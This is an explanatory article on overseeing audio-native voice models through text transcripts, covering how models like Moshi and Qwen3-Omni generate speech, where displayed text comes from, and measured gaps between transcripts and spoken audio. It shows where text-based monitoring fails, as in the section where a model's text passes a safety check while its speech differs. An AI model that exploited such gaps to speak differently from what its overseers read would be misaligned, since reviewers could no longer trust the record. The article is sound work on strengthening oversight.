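# Overseeing audio-native AI models through text transcripts

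## How audio-native models speak and where the displayed text comes from

An audio-native model is an AI model that takes in speech and produces speech without needing to convert to text in between. One example is OpenAI's GPT-Live, which has been the voice of ChatGPT since July 2026. Google offers others under the Gemini name, and several laboratories have published the designs of theirs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT, by voice conversation or dictation.

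The people who oversee audio-native models mostly read transcripts rather than listen. A supervisor reads the transcript live during the conversation, a reviewer reads it later for an audit or a complaint, and a program checks it automatically for content that should be flagged. Microsoft lists much the same uses for a speech recogniser on its cloud platform: live captions, compliance and quality review, and monitoring and moderation. How well the text can replace the audio in these uses depends on where the text came from, which depends on how the model produces speech.

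### Cascades, where the text causes the speech

Older voice systems are cascades, or chains of three models. A speech recogniser turns the user's recording into text, a text model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way. This arrangement suits an overseer well because the text model receives exactly the words in the input transcript, including any recognition mistakes, so a reviewer can see the same input in the log. The synthesiser can still garble a word, but the text it was given is also recorded.

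Developers had good reasons to move away from cascades, and *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) gives three. Delays add up along the chain to several seconds, while people in conversation answer each other after about 230 milliseconds on average. The recogniser discards tone, accent and background sound. A cascade is also designed for speakers who take turns without overlapping, although overlapping speech makes up 10 to 20% of spoken time.

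Cascades are still in use, and a product's name does not always reveal one. Google's developer guide *How to Use Audio, Image and Video* distinguishes the company's native audio models from "half-cascade" ones, which process the incoming sound directly but write the reply as text and pass it to a synthesiser. A company that runs an open model on its own machines can end up with a similar arrangement. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), a technical tutorial, reports a wait of about 146 seconds for the first sound from the audio-native model Qwen3-Omni on standard open-source software, against 0.7 seconds through the developer's cloud service. Faster software could run only the half of the model that writes text, so the tutorial attaches an ordinary synthesiser to that half. A customer would then be talking to a system called Qwen3-Omni whose speech is synthesised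 from the text.

### Audio tokens and the decoder

A language model writes by predicting one token at a time, where each token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. To produce sound the same way, it needs a vocabulary of sounds, which a codec supplies. The codec's encoder turns a waveform into numbered units called audio tokens, and its decoder turns those tokens back into a waveform.

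In Mimi, the codec that the French laboratory Kyutai built for its model Moshi, a recording arrives as 24,000 numbers per second. The encoder compresses every 80 milliseconds of it, or 1,920 numbers, into a single vector *x* of 512 numbers. The next step, quantisation, makes the units discrete. It uses codebooks, which are numbered lists of vectors that the codec learned in training. Each of Mimi's codebooks has 2,048 entries. In the standard method, the codec finds the entry *c*₁ closest to *x* in the first codebook, finds the closest match for the remainder *x* − *c*₁ in a second, and repeats this with further codebooks. The sum *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … approximates *x*, and the entry numbers are the audio tokens.

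Mimi has eight codebooks, so it turns every 80 milliseconds of sound into eight whole numbers, or 100 per second. Kyutai's one change to the standard method was to take one codebook out of the chain and train it to capture which speech sounds occur. The other seven mostly hold finer acoustic detail. The decoder looks up the entry for each number, adds the entries and expands the result into 80 milliseconds of waveform.

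The model then treats sound much as it treats words. *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 codebooks that adds audio codes to the language model's vocabulary and predicts text and audio in one sequence. The sound a listener hears therefore depends on the audio tokens and the decoder. If the model also generates text, that text affects the sound only if it affects which audio tokens the model chooses.

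Audio-native models generate text mainly because it improves their speech. A second of English speech takes three or four text tokens but 100 of Mimi's audio tokens, and language models get most of their knowledge from writing. *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (Chou, 2026) compared models with and without text on matched training data and found that adding text brought a model much of the way to the coherence of larger speech-only ones. Moshi answered 62% of one set of spoken questions correctly with its text stream and 21% without it.

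### Four ways of producing the speech

**Text first: Qwen3-Omni.** The Qwen team at Alibaba divides the work between two models, a Thinker and a Talker. In the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) the sequence runs as follows:

1. An audio encoder turns the user's speech into one vector for every 80 milliseconds.
2. The Thinker, a language model with 30 billion parameters, reads those vectors and writes the reply as text.
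3. The Talker, a tenth of that size, takes the text as it streams in, together with the conversation so far and features of the sound and images, and predicts the first audio token for the next 80 milliseconds.
4. A small module fills in the remaining audio tokens for that slice.
5. A decoder turns them into sound.

The Talker starts before the Thinker finishes, and the first sound can in theory follow after 234 milliseconds. In some earlier models, speech starts only after the text is complete, which is too slow for live conversation. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) describes SpeechGPT as working this way.

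How closely the speech depends on the text has changed between versions. In the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the Talker received both the Thinker's text and the internal representations behind it. For Qwen3-Omni, the team removed the representations of text, reasoning that they add practically nothing to the words themselves. The team points out that this separation helps oversight because a safety filter can alter the Thinker's text before the Talker speaks it. This design is the closest of the four to a cascade.

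The design is still not a cascade, because the Talker receives features of the sound and images as well as the text. It can also speak the text incorrectly. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) attributes skipped words, wrong pronunciations and ambiguous numbers to text and speech tokens running at different rates. To address this, the Qwen team interleaves the two kinds of token inside the Talker, under a rule that stops speech from running ahead of its share of the text. The team expects this to reduce such faults but not eliminate them.

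**Text and audio in parallel: Moshi.** Kyutai's model is full-duplex: it can listen and speak at the same time, without fixed turns. It advances in steps of 80 milliseconds and handles three streams, which *RetroThinker* (2026) lists as user audio, system text and system audio. That comes to 17 tokens a step: eight for the user's sound, one for Moshi's text and eight for Moshi's sound. A large network condenses all earlier steps into a context vector *z* and predicts the text token from it. A smaller network then predicts Moshi's audio tokens in order:

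- text token: P(*text* | *z*)
- *k*-th audio token: P(*audio*ₖ | *z*, *text*, *audio*₁, …, *audio*ₖ₋₁)

The streams run in parallel, but within each step the text comes first and the audio depends on it. The codec produces the user's eight tokens from the microphone audio.

When Moshi starts a word, the word's text tokens appear in the text stream, and padding follows until the next word. In English conversation about 65% of the text tokens are padding. Défossez and colleagues note that if an operator inserts the marker that ends the padding, Moshi starts talking at once, so the text stream steers the sound.

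Kyutai can shift the text and audio streams relative to each other, and the shift determines which stream sets the content. If the text runs ahead, the speech follows it and the model works as a synthesiser. If the audio runs ahead, the model works as a recogniser, producing text that follows the speech. Moshi runs with no shift. A log of the text stream looks the same in all these settings, so a reader cannot tell from the log alone whether it is a script for the speech or a record of it.

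Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, produced the text for the main body of Moshi's training audio, some 7 million hours. Moshi's text stream therefore partly learned to imitate a recogniser's output and may have picked up its tendencies. Moshi has no text stream for the user, so anyone who wants to read what the user said has to get that text elsewhere. The team thought that transcribing the user live would be too hard and that using an outside recogniser would go against the purpose of the design.

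Step-Audio 2, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, produces text and audio tokens in a single sequence. According to the *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025), StepFun added about 6,600 audio tokens to the vocabulary of a text model, which then alternates between text and audio at a fixed ratio. Software extracts the audio tokens and passes them to a decoder, which first builds a spectrogram (a map of the sound's energy at each pitch and moment) and then the waveform.

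The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar model, LFM2-Audio, which repeatedly generates six text tokens followed by twelve audio tokens. When the text is finished, the model emits an end-of-text marker and then all the remaining audio. The developers chose the ratio to keep the text ahead of the speech.

Interleaving also makes the audio tokens that the model has already produced part of the context for its next piece of text, so speaking can change what the model writes. In *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models*, Tan, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave a small version of Step-Audio 2 the same spoken mathematics questions in two modes. Its text answers were right 75% of the time when it only wrote, and 32% of the time when it also spoke. An evaluator who tests such a model in text-only mode therefore learns rather little about the text it will generate in a spoken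 conversation.

**No text guidance: MOSS-Speech.** *MOSS-Speech* (2025), from the OpenMOSS team in Shanghai, describes a model that generates speech without text guidance. Speech and text share the first 32 of its 36 layers, then split into two four-layer branches, one predicting text tokens and the other speech tokens. For a spoken answer, the model uses the speech branch to produce one audio token for every 80 milliseconds of sound, and a decoder turns the tokens into audio. This process creates no text stream to display. The model can write an answer if instructed to, but that would be a second answer to the question, not a transcript of the spoken one.

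The MOSS-Speech team argues that text slows the model down and limits what it can express, since laughter and hesitation have no natural written form. Its results partly support doing without text. On two of three sets of spoken questions, MOSS-Speech nearly matched GLM-4-Voice, which uses text guidance (64% against 66%, and 37% against 38%). On the third, a set of trivia questions, it scored 29% against 43%. Removing text guidance still lowers performance, though by less than it used to. This matters for oversight because developers would lose their main reason to generate the text that supervisors read if it no longer improved performance.

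### The four origins of displayed text

A supervisor's screen shows an input transcript of what the user said and an output transcript of what the model said. Either may come from more than one source.

| Origin of the text | What it is evidence of | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Separate recogniser on the user's audio | The words another model found in the user's recording | What the audio-native model took from the same recording, including tone and background sound |
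| The model's own text stream | The words the model generated before or alongside its speech | Whether the sound contains those words, and how it delivers them |
| Recogniser on the output audio | The words that a machine listener found in the finished sound | What the text stream contained, and whether an odd word is the model's error or the recogniser's |
| Second pass by the same model | What the model writes when its instructions are to transcribe | What it took from the audio in the pass that produced the reply |

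The text stream feeds into the model's speech, and a recogniser transcribes the resulting audio. Researchers collect both texts to check whether the model spoke what it wrote, which a supervisor with only the text stream could not do. Tan and colleagues scored the internal text directly, ran Whisper on the audio, and found that the spoken answers were correct somewhat less often than the written ones. *VocalBench-zh* (2025) compares speech and text in Mandarin and finds that many models keep them well aligned in short answers, but several do so less well in long ones.

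The second pass is the least familiar of the four. OpenAI's developer guide calls it "out-of-band transcription". After the user's turn, the developer's program sends a second request to the same model in the same session, replacing the usual instructions with instructions to transcribe, and marks the request so that the result stays out of the conversation. Because the same model processes the same audio, its text may be closer to what shaped the reply than an unrelated recogniser's would be. But the second request is a separate run with different instructions, so there is no guarantee that both runs recognised the same words. The model being overseen also produces the transcript, so a fault that distorts its replies could distort the transcript too.

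### What OpenAI and Google state about their transcripts

Displayed text may not always come from a separate process, but it does for the user's side of one major product. OpenAI's *Realtime* reference, which covers the interface developers use to build on its voice models, explains that the models accept audio natively and that a separate recogniser produces the input transcript, which developers should treat as a rough guide. The voice model never receives this text, which may even arrive after the reply has begun because the two processes run independently. Developers choose the recogniser from a list, so changing that setting can change what a supervisor reads without changing what the voice model receives.

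The origin of the assistant's transcript is less clear. In the same reference, OpenAI states that a transcript "will always be present if the output type is audio", but the description of that field doesn't say how the transcript is produced. *Class ResponseAudioTranscriptDeltaEvent*, a documentation page for OpenAI's Java library, uses the phrase "model-generated transcription of audio output". That could mean a text stream from the voice model or the output of a recogniser, which is also a model. "Transcription of audio" fits the recogniser better, but one phrase in library documentation is weak evidence.

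According to Google's guide, the Live API, its counterpart to OpenAI's interface, transcribes user input and model output by default and returns the text in separate fields from the audio. Google does not name the model that writes the transcripts. The guide describes native audio models as working "without intermediate text conversion", but I would not rely on that phrase to identify the source of the output transcript. Read strictly, it would rule out a text stream and leave a recogniser or a second pass as the source. However, Kyutai also calls Moshi a speech-to-speech model, and Moshi generates text at every step.

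When a developer links several agents so that one can hand a conversation to another, Google's software turns on transcription regardless of the developer's setting, because the next agent gets its context from the transcript. Any errors in the transcript therefore become part of that context.

OpenAI's newest voice model casts further doubt on the assumption. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), the model "natively provides ASR [automatic speech recognition] transcripts and response text". In OpenAI's migration guide for developers, the user's captions and the assistant's captions arrive as separate events. Read most literally, "natively" means that GPT-Live-1 writes both texts itself, which would make its input transcript better evidence of what the model took from the audio than a separate recogniser's text is. It could also mean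 only that the service includes a recogniser that developers used to configure themselves. The announcement is unclear on this point. An overseer who moves from the older interface to GPT-Live-1 should not assume that the input transcript is the same kind of evidence as before.

GPT-Live-1's logs can also contain text written by another model. GPT-Live-1 can pass harder questions to a text model such as GPT-6 Astra, which returns a written answer for it to use. That answer resembles an output transcript and may appear near one in a log, but it shows only what the text model wrote. The voice model may have shortened or reworded it when speaking.

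### Word error rate

Any difference in content between a transcript and the audio it stands for is a divergence. The usual way to count differences between two texts is the word error rate, or WER:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here N is the number of words in the reference text, which counts as correct. S is the number of words that the other text replaces, D the number it leaves out and I the number it adds, using the alignment that needs the fewest changes. Suppose a model says "do not take the tablets with milk" (N = 7), and the transcript reads "do take the tablet with the milk". The transcript omits "not", replaces "tablets" with "tablet" and adds a second "the". So S, D and I are each 1, and WER = 3/7, or about 43%.

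The formula needs a trustworthy reference, which can be a transcript made by a person listening to the audio or a script that existed in advance. The OpenMOSS team synthesised training speech for MOSS-Speech from scripts, and discarded every clip whose recognised text had a WER of 20% or more against its script. If an overseer instead compares a model's text stream with a speech recogniser's transcript of the audio, the result is a rate of disagreement, which doesn't show which text is wrong.

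WER also gives every word the same weight. In the example, the two harmless errors contribute 29 percentage points and the missing "not", which reverses the advice, contributes 14.

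## Checking the text of what the user said

To judge a reply, a reviewer has to know what the model understood the user to say. If a booking assistant reserves a table for the wrong day, it may have misheard the day, or it may have heard correctly and made a mistake afterwards. Better audio or a clarifying question might fix a mishearing, but a later mistake requires a change to the model or its instructions. In a cascade, the reviewer can tell from the log which error occurred. With an audio-native model, this may not be possible, because a separate model usually produces the input transcript.

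### Why the transcript and the model can disagree

In OpenAI's Realtime API, the user's speech collects in a buffer until voice detection registers a pause, and the service then adds the buffered audio to the conversation as a user turn. The voice model generates its reply from that audio. If the developer has turned transcription on, a separate recogniser also transcribes the audio. OpenAI calls this transcript a rough guide because it "may diverge somewhat from the model's interpretation".

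OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) gives an example in which the transcript reads "I had otoo accident" and the voice model replies, "Got it, you had an auto accident."

Developers describe worse errors on forums. In the thread *Gemini Live API*, Sathurshanath reports telling a Gemini voice model "My wifi doesn't work" and seeing the app display "My wife isn't well", though the model answered the question about wifi. Others in the thread report similar trouble with later versions, up to Gemini 3.8, and one describes Chinese speech being transcribed as Japanese or Korean text. These are single cases, and people tend to post when something has gone wrong, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

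In *Inaccurate Transcript Despite Correct Realtime Understanding*, Royi describes Hebrew conversations with OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2.1 in which the replies made sense but much of the transcript was gibberish. Royi asked LiveKit, whose software connected the app to the model, how to get the transcript that the model itself was using. The answer was that none exists, because the model works on the audio without first converting it to text. LiveKit's software can send a copy of the audio to another recogniser, so Royi set one up, but the review screen kept showing the first recogniser's text. Royi got correct transcripts by turning off the first recogniser and reading the second one's output directly, but this left the user's side of the review screen blank. A reviewer who sees bad transcripts should therefore check which recogniser's text the screen is showing.

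User transcripts can also arrive late. According to LiveKit, those from audio-native models can be considerably delayed and often arrive after the agent's response. A supervisor watching live may therefore read the answer before the question, and a log that lists events by arrival records them in that order. In the Realtime API, a program can avoid this by using turn identifiers to match each transcript to its turn. GPT-Live has no fixed turns. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* explains that the user's words arrive unevenly, in fragments with approximate start and end times, and that no event marks the end of a turn. The developer has to decide where one remark stops and the next begins.

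Sometimes the text is missing. Input transcription in the Realtime API is off by default, and when it is on, a transcription request can fail. Voice detection can also miss speech that the model still picks up, and the session's events then show silence followed by a relevant answer. In a second forum thread titled *Gemini Live API*, a developer using Gemini for captions reported that the text stopped for 5 to 10 seconds at a time and then resumed, sometimes garbled.

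### Blaming or clearing the model wrongly

Someone who reads "My wife isn't well" followed by help with a home network will probably mark the reply as irrelevant or even callous, and a program that grades replies from the log would likely do the same. If the recogniser does badly on a particular accent or language, the voice model will appear to serve those speakers badly even where it interprets their speech correctly. A reply that would make sense for words that sound like the transcript suggests a recogniser error. In this example, "wife isn't" sounds close to "wifi doesn't", so the mistake is more likely in the transcript than in the reply.

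Reviewers will find it harder to notice when the model misheard and the transcript is right. Suppose a patient tells a clinic's voice assistant, "I take fifteen milligrams." The recogniser transcribes this correctly, but the model hears "fifty." If the model answers, "Thanks, I've added that to your notes," the reviewer sees nothing wrong in the transcript and clears the exchange, even though the notes contain the wrong dose.

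A mishearing like this becomes visible only if the reply or a later action repeats the detail. A reviewer can compare the transcript with the values the model passed to other software, such as the dose in the notes. Developers can help by having the assistant read back anything important. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* advises clarifying important dates, names and numbers when the user's intent is uncertain.

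A read-back helps only if someone checks it. In a demonstration that OpenAI published, a caller gives an insurance policy number. The recogniser writes AG007-PX75, and the model reads back EG007-PX75. The caller objects, "No, I said X007-PX75," and this time the recogniser gets it right. The model thanks the caller for clarifying, says it has the number now, and repeats EG007-PX75. A reviewer skimming the log would see a correct transcript followed by a confirmation. The log doesn't show whether the model misheard the number twice or heard the correction and copied the number from its own earlier reply.

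A bad transcript can also cause harm when the voice model interprets the audio correctly, because other software may act on the text. GPT-Live can hand a task to a backend that the developer runs. OpenAI says the task notification does not contain the user's request, so the developer's program has to work it out from the transcripts, which "may contain mistakes". The service does not automatically send the backend any audio. If the transcript says "wife is down" instead of "wifi is down", the backend could look up advice for a sick spouse even if the voice model interpreted the words correctly. OpenAI's suggested instructions tell the backend to ask about unclear details instead of guessing. Filters that block user requests based on a transcript can also act on its mistakes.

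Listening to the recording resolves most disputes about what the user said. In the Realtime API, a program can retrieve the user's audio as the server holds it, after noise reduction and voice detection. This is a better record of what reached the model than a recording from the user's phone, because OpenAI's noise filter may have changed or removed something. It may also be better than the audio an outside recogniser received, because LiveKit sends the recogniser its copy before OpenAI filters the sound. For GPT-Live, OpenAI offers a stereo file with the user on the left channel. The file is available for 30 days, but only if the developer turned on storage when the session began.

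### Out-of-band transcription

A recording shows what audio reached the model but not how the model interpreted it. Out-of-band transcription, the second pass by the same model, is meant to give a closer view of that interpretation. In OpenAI's version, the developer's program requests text only and sets the conversation to "none", which keeps the result out of the model's context. The program also labels the request so that it can tell the transcript from the reply. The model processes the whole session so far unless the program limits the request to the latest turn by giving that turn's identifier.

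OpenAI's sample transcription prompt is roughly 1,800 tokens long. It requires a verbatim transcript, including filler words, false starts and grammatical mistakes, and forbids tidying. The model may use earlier turns only to resolve an ambiguity, and should return nothing if the user was silent. Some lines need editing before use. For example, one instructs the model to preserve what "the transcription model produced", but the voice model receives no such text.

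In OpenAI's demonstrations, the second pass often did better than the recogniser. It transcribed the words "this is important", which the recogniser missed. The caller had earlier spelled their surname "Hoque", and the second pass, with the whole session available, spelled it the same way. The recogniser wrote "Haq", and in another session it wrote the name in Arabic script. But these examples come from one caller in a few short sessions, and OpenAI gives no error rate for either method.

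OpenAI estimates that the second pass costs about 3 to 5 times as much as the separate recogniser when it processes only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much when it processes the full session. In the full-session example, six turns cost 4.1 cents with the second pass and 0.2 cents with the recogniser. With the full session, the cost per turn also tends to rise during a conversation because the model processes the earlier turns again with each request.

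The estimate for the latest turn may be too low. The usage logs for that example show no audio tokens in the second pass, even though the transcripts clearly depend on the audio. The recogniser counted 320 audio tokens over the six logged turns. At the voice model's listed price, these would add about a cent and raise the cost multiple from about five to about eight.

These figures are also from November 2025, and OpenAI plans to shut down both models in the comparison, gpt-realtime and gpt-4o-transcribe, in early 2027. According to OpenAI's current price list, the newer gpt-realtime-2.1 costs the same as gpt-realtime for audio input and 50% more for text output. Among the newer recognisers, gpt-transcribe costs $0.0045 a minute and gpt-live-transcribe costs $0.017. The cost multiple now depends heavily on which recogniser a developer would otherwise use.

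### Why a second pass is not a record of the first

Write *a* for the user's audio and *h* for the conversation so far. The reply and the out-of-band transcript are separate samples from the same model:

- reply: drawn from P(*reply* | *a*, *h*, *assistant instructions*)
- transcript: drawn from P(*transcript* | *a*, *h*, *transcription instructions*)

If the program sends only the latest turn, *h* drops out of the second line as well. Either way, the second line includes nothing from the run that produced the reply. When a recording is ambiguous between "fifteen" and "fifty", the model can interpret it as one number when replying and the other when transcribing. The instructions can also affect the transcription. For example, OpenAI's sample transcription prompt describes the expected format of a policy number, which makes some readings of a mumbled number more likely than others. A model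 that goes from audio to reply need not settle on the exact wording of what it heard, so there may be no definite sentence to recover.

The two runs differed in the policy-number exchange. The second pass wrote X007-PX75 both times, while the replies gave EG007-PX75. The program had sent only the latest turn with each second request, so the model's earlier mistake could not have influenced the transcript. In another demonstration, the recogniser wrote "Hello" and the second pass wrote "Hello. How can I help you today?" The extra words are what an assistant would say, so the second pass probably invented them.

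A second pass is therefore most useful as a check on the recogniser's version of what the user said. If the two match, the words are probably right, and if they differ, someone should listen to that turn. Even when they match, the model may still have misheard the user when it replied.

As a different workaround, one contributor to the Sathurshanath thread has Gemini write out the user's request and pass it to a tool, which forwards it to a text model, before Gemini answers. An instruction to correct the text from context makes it more accurate but can change the wording, so it is no longer a verbatim transcript. Unlike an out-of-band transcript, this text is part of the live conversation and can influence the reply. Researchers can test how much a model relies on such text when it also has the audio.

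### Corrupting the transcript to see what the model uses

In *Listening or Reading?*, Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on speech translation. They extended a 7-billion-parameter translation model to accept English speech and translate it into six European languages. The model transcribes the speech, then translates it with both the recording and the transcript in its context, so in principle it can use the recording to correct a mistake in the transcript. For comparison, the researchers also ran the same model as a cascade, translating from the transcript alone.

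The researchers took correct transcripts and replaced a run of words in each with unrelated but grammatical text of the same length. For instance, "The crust is about 70 km thick on the near side" became "The sun shines about 70 km thick on the near side". The replacements covered between 2.5% and 30% of the words. The researchers gave the model each corrupted transcript along with the original recording, and scored the translations with xCOMET, a program that predicts how people would rate them. If the model was using the recording, its scores should have dropped less than the cascade's.

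The model made little use of the audio. As the corruption increased, translation quality fell at almost the same rate with the recording as without it. The researchers also estimated that speech accounted for only about 2% of the input's contribution to the translation, averaged over the model's layers.

The model became more robust to transcript errors when the researchers corrupted the transcripts in a quarter of its training samples. Its translations then got only slightly worse even with 30% of the transcript's words replaced, and its translations from normal transcripts were no worse than before. Speech still contributed only about 5%, so the model continued to rely mainly on the transcript but could use the audio to recover when the text was wrong. Leaving the transcript out of three quarters of the speech-translation samples instead made the model only slightly more robust.

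A transcript from the original model is good evidence of what determined the output, including any mistakes. The retrained model, however, can produce a correct translation after a wrong transcript, as in the wifi case. The two models have the same architecture and produce the same kind of log, so a reviewer could not tell from the design whether a transcript was good evidence of what determined the output.

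The experiment used one fairly small model and a task that stays close to the speaker's wording, so the percentages may not hold for conversation. The results also don't apply to the Realtime API's input transcript, which never reaches the voice model. They would apply to GPT-Live-1 if that model writes its own input transcripts, as OpenAI's announcement may imply. OpenAI could run such a test, but customers probably could not, because it requires changing the transcript inside the model's context before the model answers.

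## Measuring how far the text departs from what the model said aloud

Anyone who has a recording of an audio-native model's speech can compare it with the output transcript, using only a speech recogniser and a short program. This is easier than checking what the model heard, because a reviewer cannot look up which words it took from a user's recording. Researchers have compared speech with transcripts for more than a dozen models, and the disagreement ranges from about 1% of the text to more than two thirds.

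### How to make the comparison

1. Save the model's audio and the output transcript as they arrive, and log how much of the audio the user's device played.
2. Run an independent speech recogniser over the audio, meaning one that has no access to the model's text.
3. Normalise both texts, so that the same words look the same in each.
4. Align the two texts word by word, using the fewest changes.
5. Compute the WER, with the output transcript as the reference.
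6. Read the differences and sort them into missing speech, extra speech, changed facts and harmless wording.

The log of what the device played matters because the audio the user heard can differ from the audio the model produced. Microsoft's *realtime audio reference* explains that the server produces audio faster than the device plays it, so an interruption can leave several words received but unplayed. The developer's program can then have the server cut the unplayed part. This also deletes the server's text transcript, so that text the user never heard stays out of the model's context. A developer who relies on the server's copy may have no transcript left to compare. Comparing the received audio with the played audio also helps to locate a fault. If a sentence was received but not played, an interruption or the device cut it off. If it is in neither recording, the server never sent it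 as sound.

The recogniser should also be one that played no part in training the model. For example, Moshi's training text came mostly from Whisper, so if Whisper also transcribes Moshi's speech, a match between the transcript and Moshi's text could partly reflect tendencies Moshi learned from Whisper. Any recogniser may also hide a mistake in the model's speech by replacing an odd word with a likelier one.

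Normalising removes formatting differences, such as capitalisation, punctuation, and whether a number is written "eleven thousand" or "11,000". Too much normalising also removes evidence of how the model spoke. If a program strips hyphens, a name the model spelled aloud as T-H-O-M-P-S-O-N becomes identical to the same name spoken as a word.

With the output transcript as the reference, the four kinds of difference usually look like this:

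| Kind of difference | Pattern in the alignment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing speech | A run of deletions | The transcript ends with a sentence that is not in the audio |
| Extra speech | A run of insertions | The audio continues after the transcript stops |
| Changed facts | Often a single substitution | "11,000 yen" in the text, "111,000 yen" in the audio |
| Harmless wording | Small scattered changes | "it is" in the text, "it's" in the audio |

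Someone still has to read the differences, because the patterns are only a guide: a single deletion may be a dropped "not".

### Consistency scores for twelve models

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TELEVAL*, ran a comparison of this kind on twelve models. TELEVAL is a benchmark from China Telecom with more than 40,000 samples, most of them for conversation in Chinese. Its program transcribes each spoken response, normalises the transcript and the model's text in the same way, and computes a consistency score:

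consistency = 1 − WER

Chinese writing has no spaces between words, so for Chinese the program uses the character error rate, which is the same formula with characters in place of words. Paraformer transcribed the Chinese speech, and Whisper transcribed the English. The benchmark also automatically estimates how good the audio sounds, on a scale up to 5.

| Model | Speech-text consistency | Estimated audio quality |
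|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 98.83% | 3.46 |
| LLaMA-Omni2 | 98.22% | 3.49 |
| Freeze-Omni | 98.14% | 3.48 |
| GPT4o-Audio | 98.06% | 3.46 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 97.86% | 3.48 |
| Kimi-Audio | 96.73% | 3.40 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 95.74% | 3.48 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 94.45% | 3.38 |
| StepAudio2-mini | 94.31% | 3.22 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 91.31% | 3.40 |
| SpeechGPT-2.0-preview | 83.34% | 2.45 |
| Mimo-Audio-Instruct | 31.61% | 1.80 |

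In Chinese, a score of 98.83% means that about one character in 85 differs, and 94.31% means about one in 18. So for most of these models, the text is a good guide to the general content of the speech, but a single wrong character can change a number.

The two models with the lowest consistency also had the worst audio. They may have spoken different words from the ones they wrote, or their speech may have been too poor for the recogniser to transcribe accurately. Li and colleagues warn that transcription errors can add to the measured discrepancy. A low score needs investigating even if poor audio caused it, since a person might not understand the speech either.

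Mimo-Audio-Instruct had the highest safety and morality score of the twelve models, 99.36%, but that score was based on its written responses. The match between its speech and its text was below one third, so the safety score gives little assurance about what a user would hear.

An average can also hide rare but serious faults. Suppose the speech matches the transcript in 999 replies out of 1,000, and in the remaining reply the voice adds as many extra words as the transcript contains. The consistency score averaged over replies is still 99.9%, so an overseer should look at the worst replies as well as the average.

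### Allowing for the recogniser's mistakes

Even if a model says exactly what it writes, the recogniser will get some words wrong and the WER will be above zero. One way to estimate this error is to run the same recogniser on speech with a known script.

*F-Actor* (Züfle, Klejch and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for both kinds of speech. The team trained F-Actor, a small full-duplex model with a text stream, on about 2,000 hours of synthetic two-person conversations. They then had two copies talk to each other and compared the text streams with a speech recogniser's transcript of the audio.

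They varied two things. One was the alignment of the text stream. With utterance-level alignment, the model writes the text of a whole utterance and then pads until the next. With word-level alignment it pads after each word, so the text keeps pace with the speech. The other was how long the audio waits behind the text, in steps of 80 milliseconds. The WER between text and audio came out as follows:

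| Audio delay | Utterance-level alignment | Word-level alignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.19% | 33.40% |
| 80 milliseconds | 17.35% | 19.53% |
| 160 milliseconds | 15.18% | 8.35% |

Züfle and colleagues summarise the improvement as a fall from over 23% to about 7.2%. The lower figure comes from a version that used word-level alignment and the longer delay, and left out the input that sets the speaker's voice. With that input, the figure was 8.35%. Word-level alignment helped only with the longer delay, and with no delay it made the match between text and speech much worse.

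For the test conversations from their dataset, which have scripts, the WER was 4.5%. It is tempting to subtract this from 7.2% and conclude that F-Actor departs from its own text in 2.7% of words. To see why that is only rough, let *T* be the text stream, *A* the words in the audio and *R* the recogniser's transcript. Write d(*X*, *Y*) for the smallest number of word changes that turns one text into another. The measurement gives d(*T*, *R*), but the overseer wants d(*T*, *A*). These distances obey the triangle inequality:

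d(*T*, *R*) − d(*A*, *R*) ≤ d(*T*, *A*) ≤ d(*T*, *R*) + d(*A*, *R*)

If the recogniser's own error d(*A*, *R*) is 4.5% of the words and the measured disagreement is 7.2%, the true divergence could be from 2.7% to 11.7%. It is at the lower limit, the difference between the two figures, if every recogniser mistake adds to the measured disagreement. But a recogniser mistake can also hide a divergence. Suppose the text stream contains "tablets", the voice says "tablet", and the recogniser writes "tablets". The comparison shows a match even though the model and the recogniser have each made an error.

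Even this range depends on the recogniser being equally accurate on F-Actor's speech and the reference speech. F-Actor's speech scored lower on an automatic measure of naturalness, so the recogniser may have made more mistakes on it. The 4.5% may also include errors by the speech synthesiser that produced the reference conversations, which sometimes departed from its scripts. Züfle and colleagues dropped about a quarter of their training conversations because the speech and script did not match. A more reliable correction is to have a person transcribe some of the model's own audio, which measures the recogniser's error on that voice.

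The model's sampling settings also affect its scores. F-Actor's WER rose somewhat when the team let it sample tokens more freely. Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so their scores may be better than users of the same models would get. An overseer should measure the model with the settings used in deployment.

### How far the text must run ahead of the speech

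F-Actor's results suggest that a model speaks its text more accurately if the text comes slightly before the sound. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *An LLM Is All You Need*. In their system, from the company AveraLabs, one model writes the reply and another, the talker, turns the text into audio tokens, both in steps of 80 milliseconds. The researchers trained four talkers that differed only in the text lead, the time between receiving a word and having to say it. They had each talker speak the text of 150 dialogues not in its training data and compared a speech recogniser's transcript of the audio with that text.

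With no lead, the WER was 19.9 percentage points higher than with a lead of 320 milliseconds, and almost four times as high, which implies rates of roughly 27% and 7%. The talker without a lead skipped few words but often said a different one. Substitutions made up about two thirds of the gap, and insertions most of the rest. A lead of 160 milliseconds closed most of the gap, and 480 milliseconds was no better than 320. One likely reason for the errors without a lead is that a word can take several text tokens, so the talker has to begin some words before it has all their tokens.

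An overseer can ask a developer how large the text lead is. A text stream with no lead needs closer checking, although the percentages may not carry over to other models. Moshi, for example, has no shift between text and audio, but Kyutai trained it on far more speech than either of these teams used.

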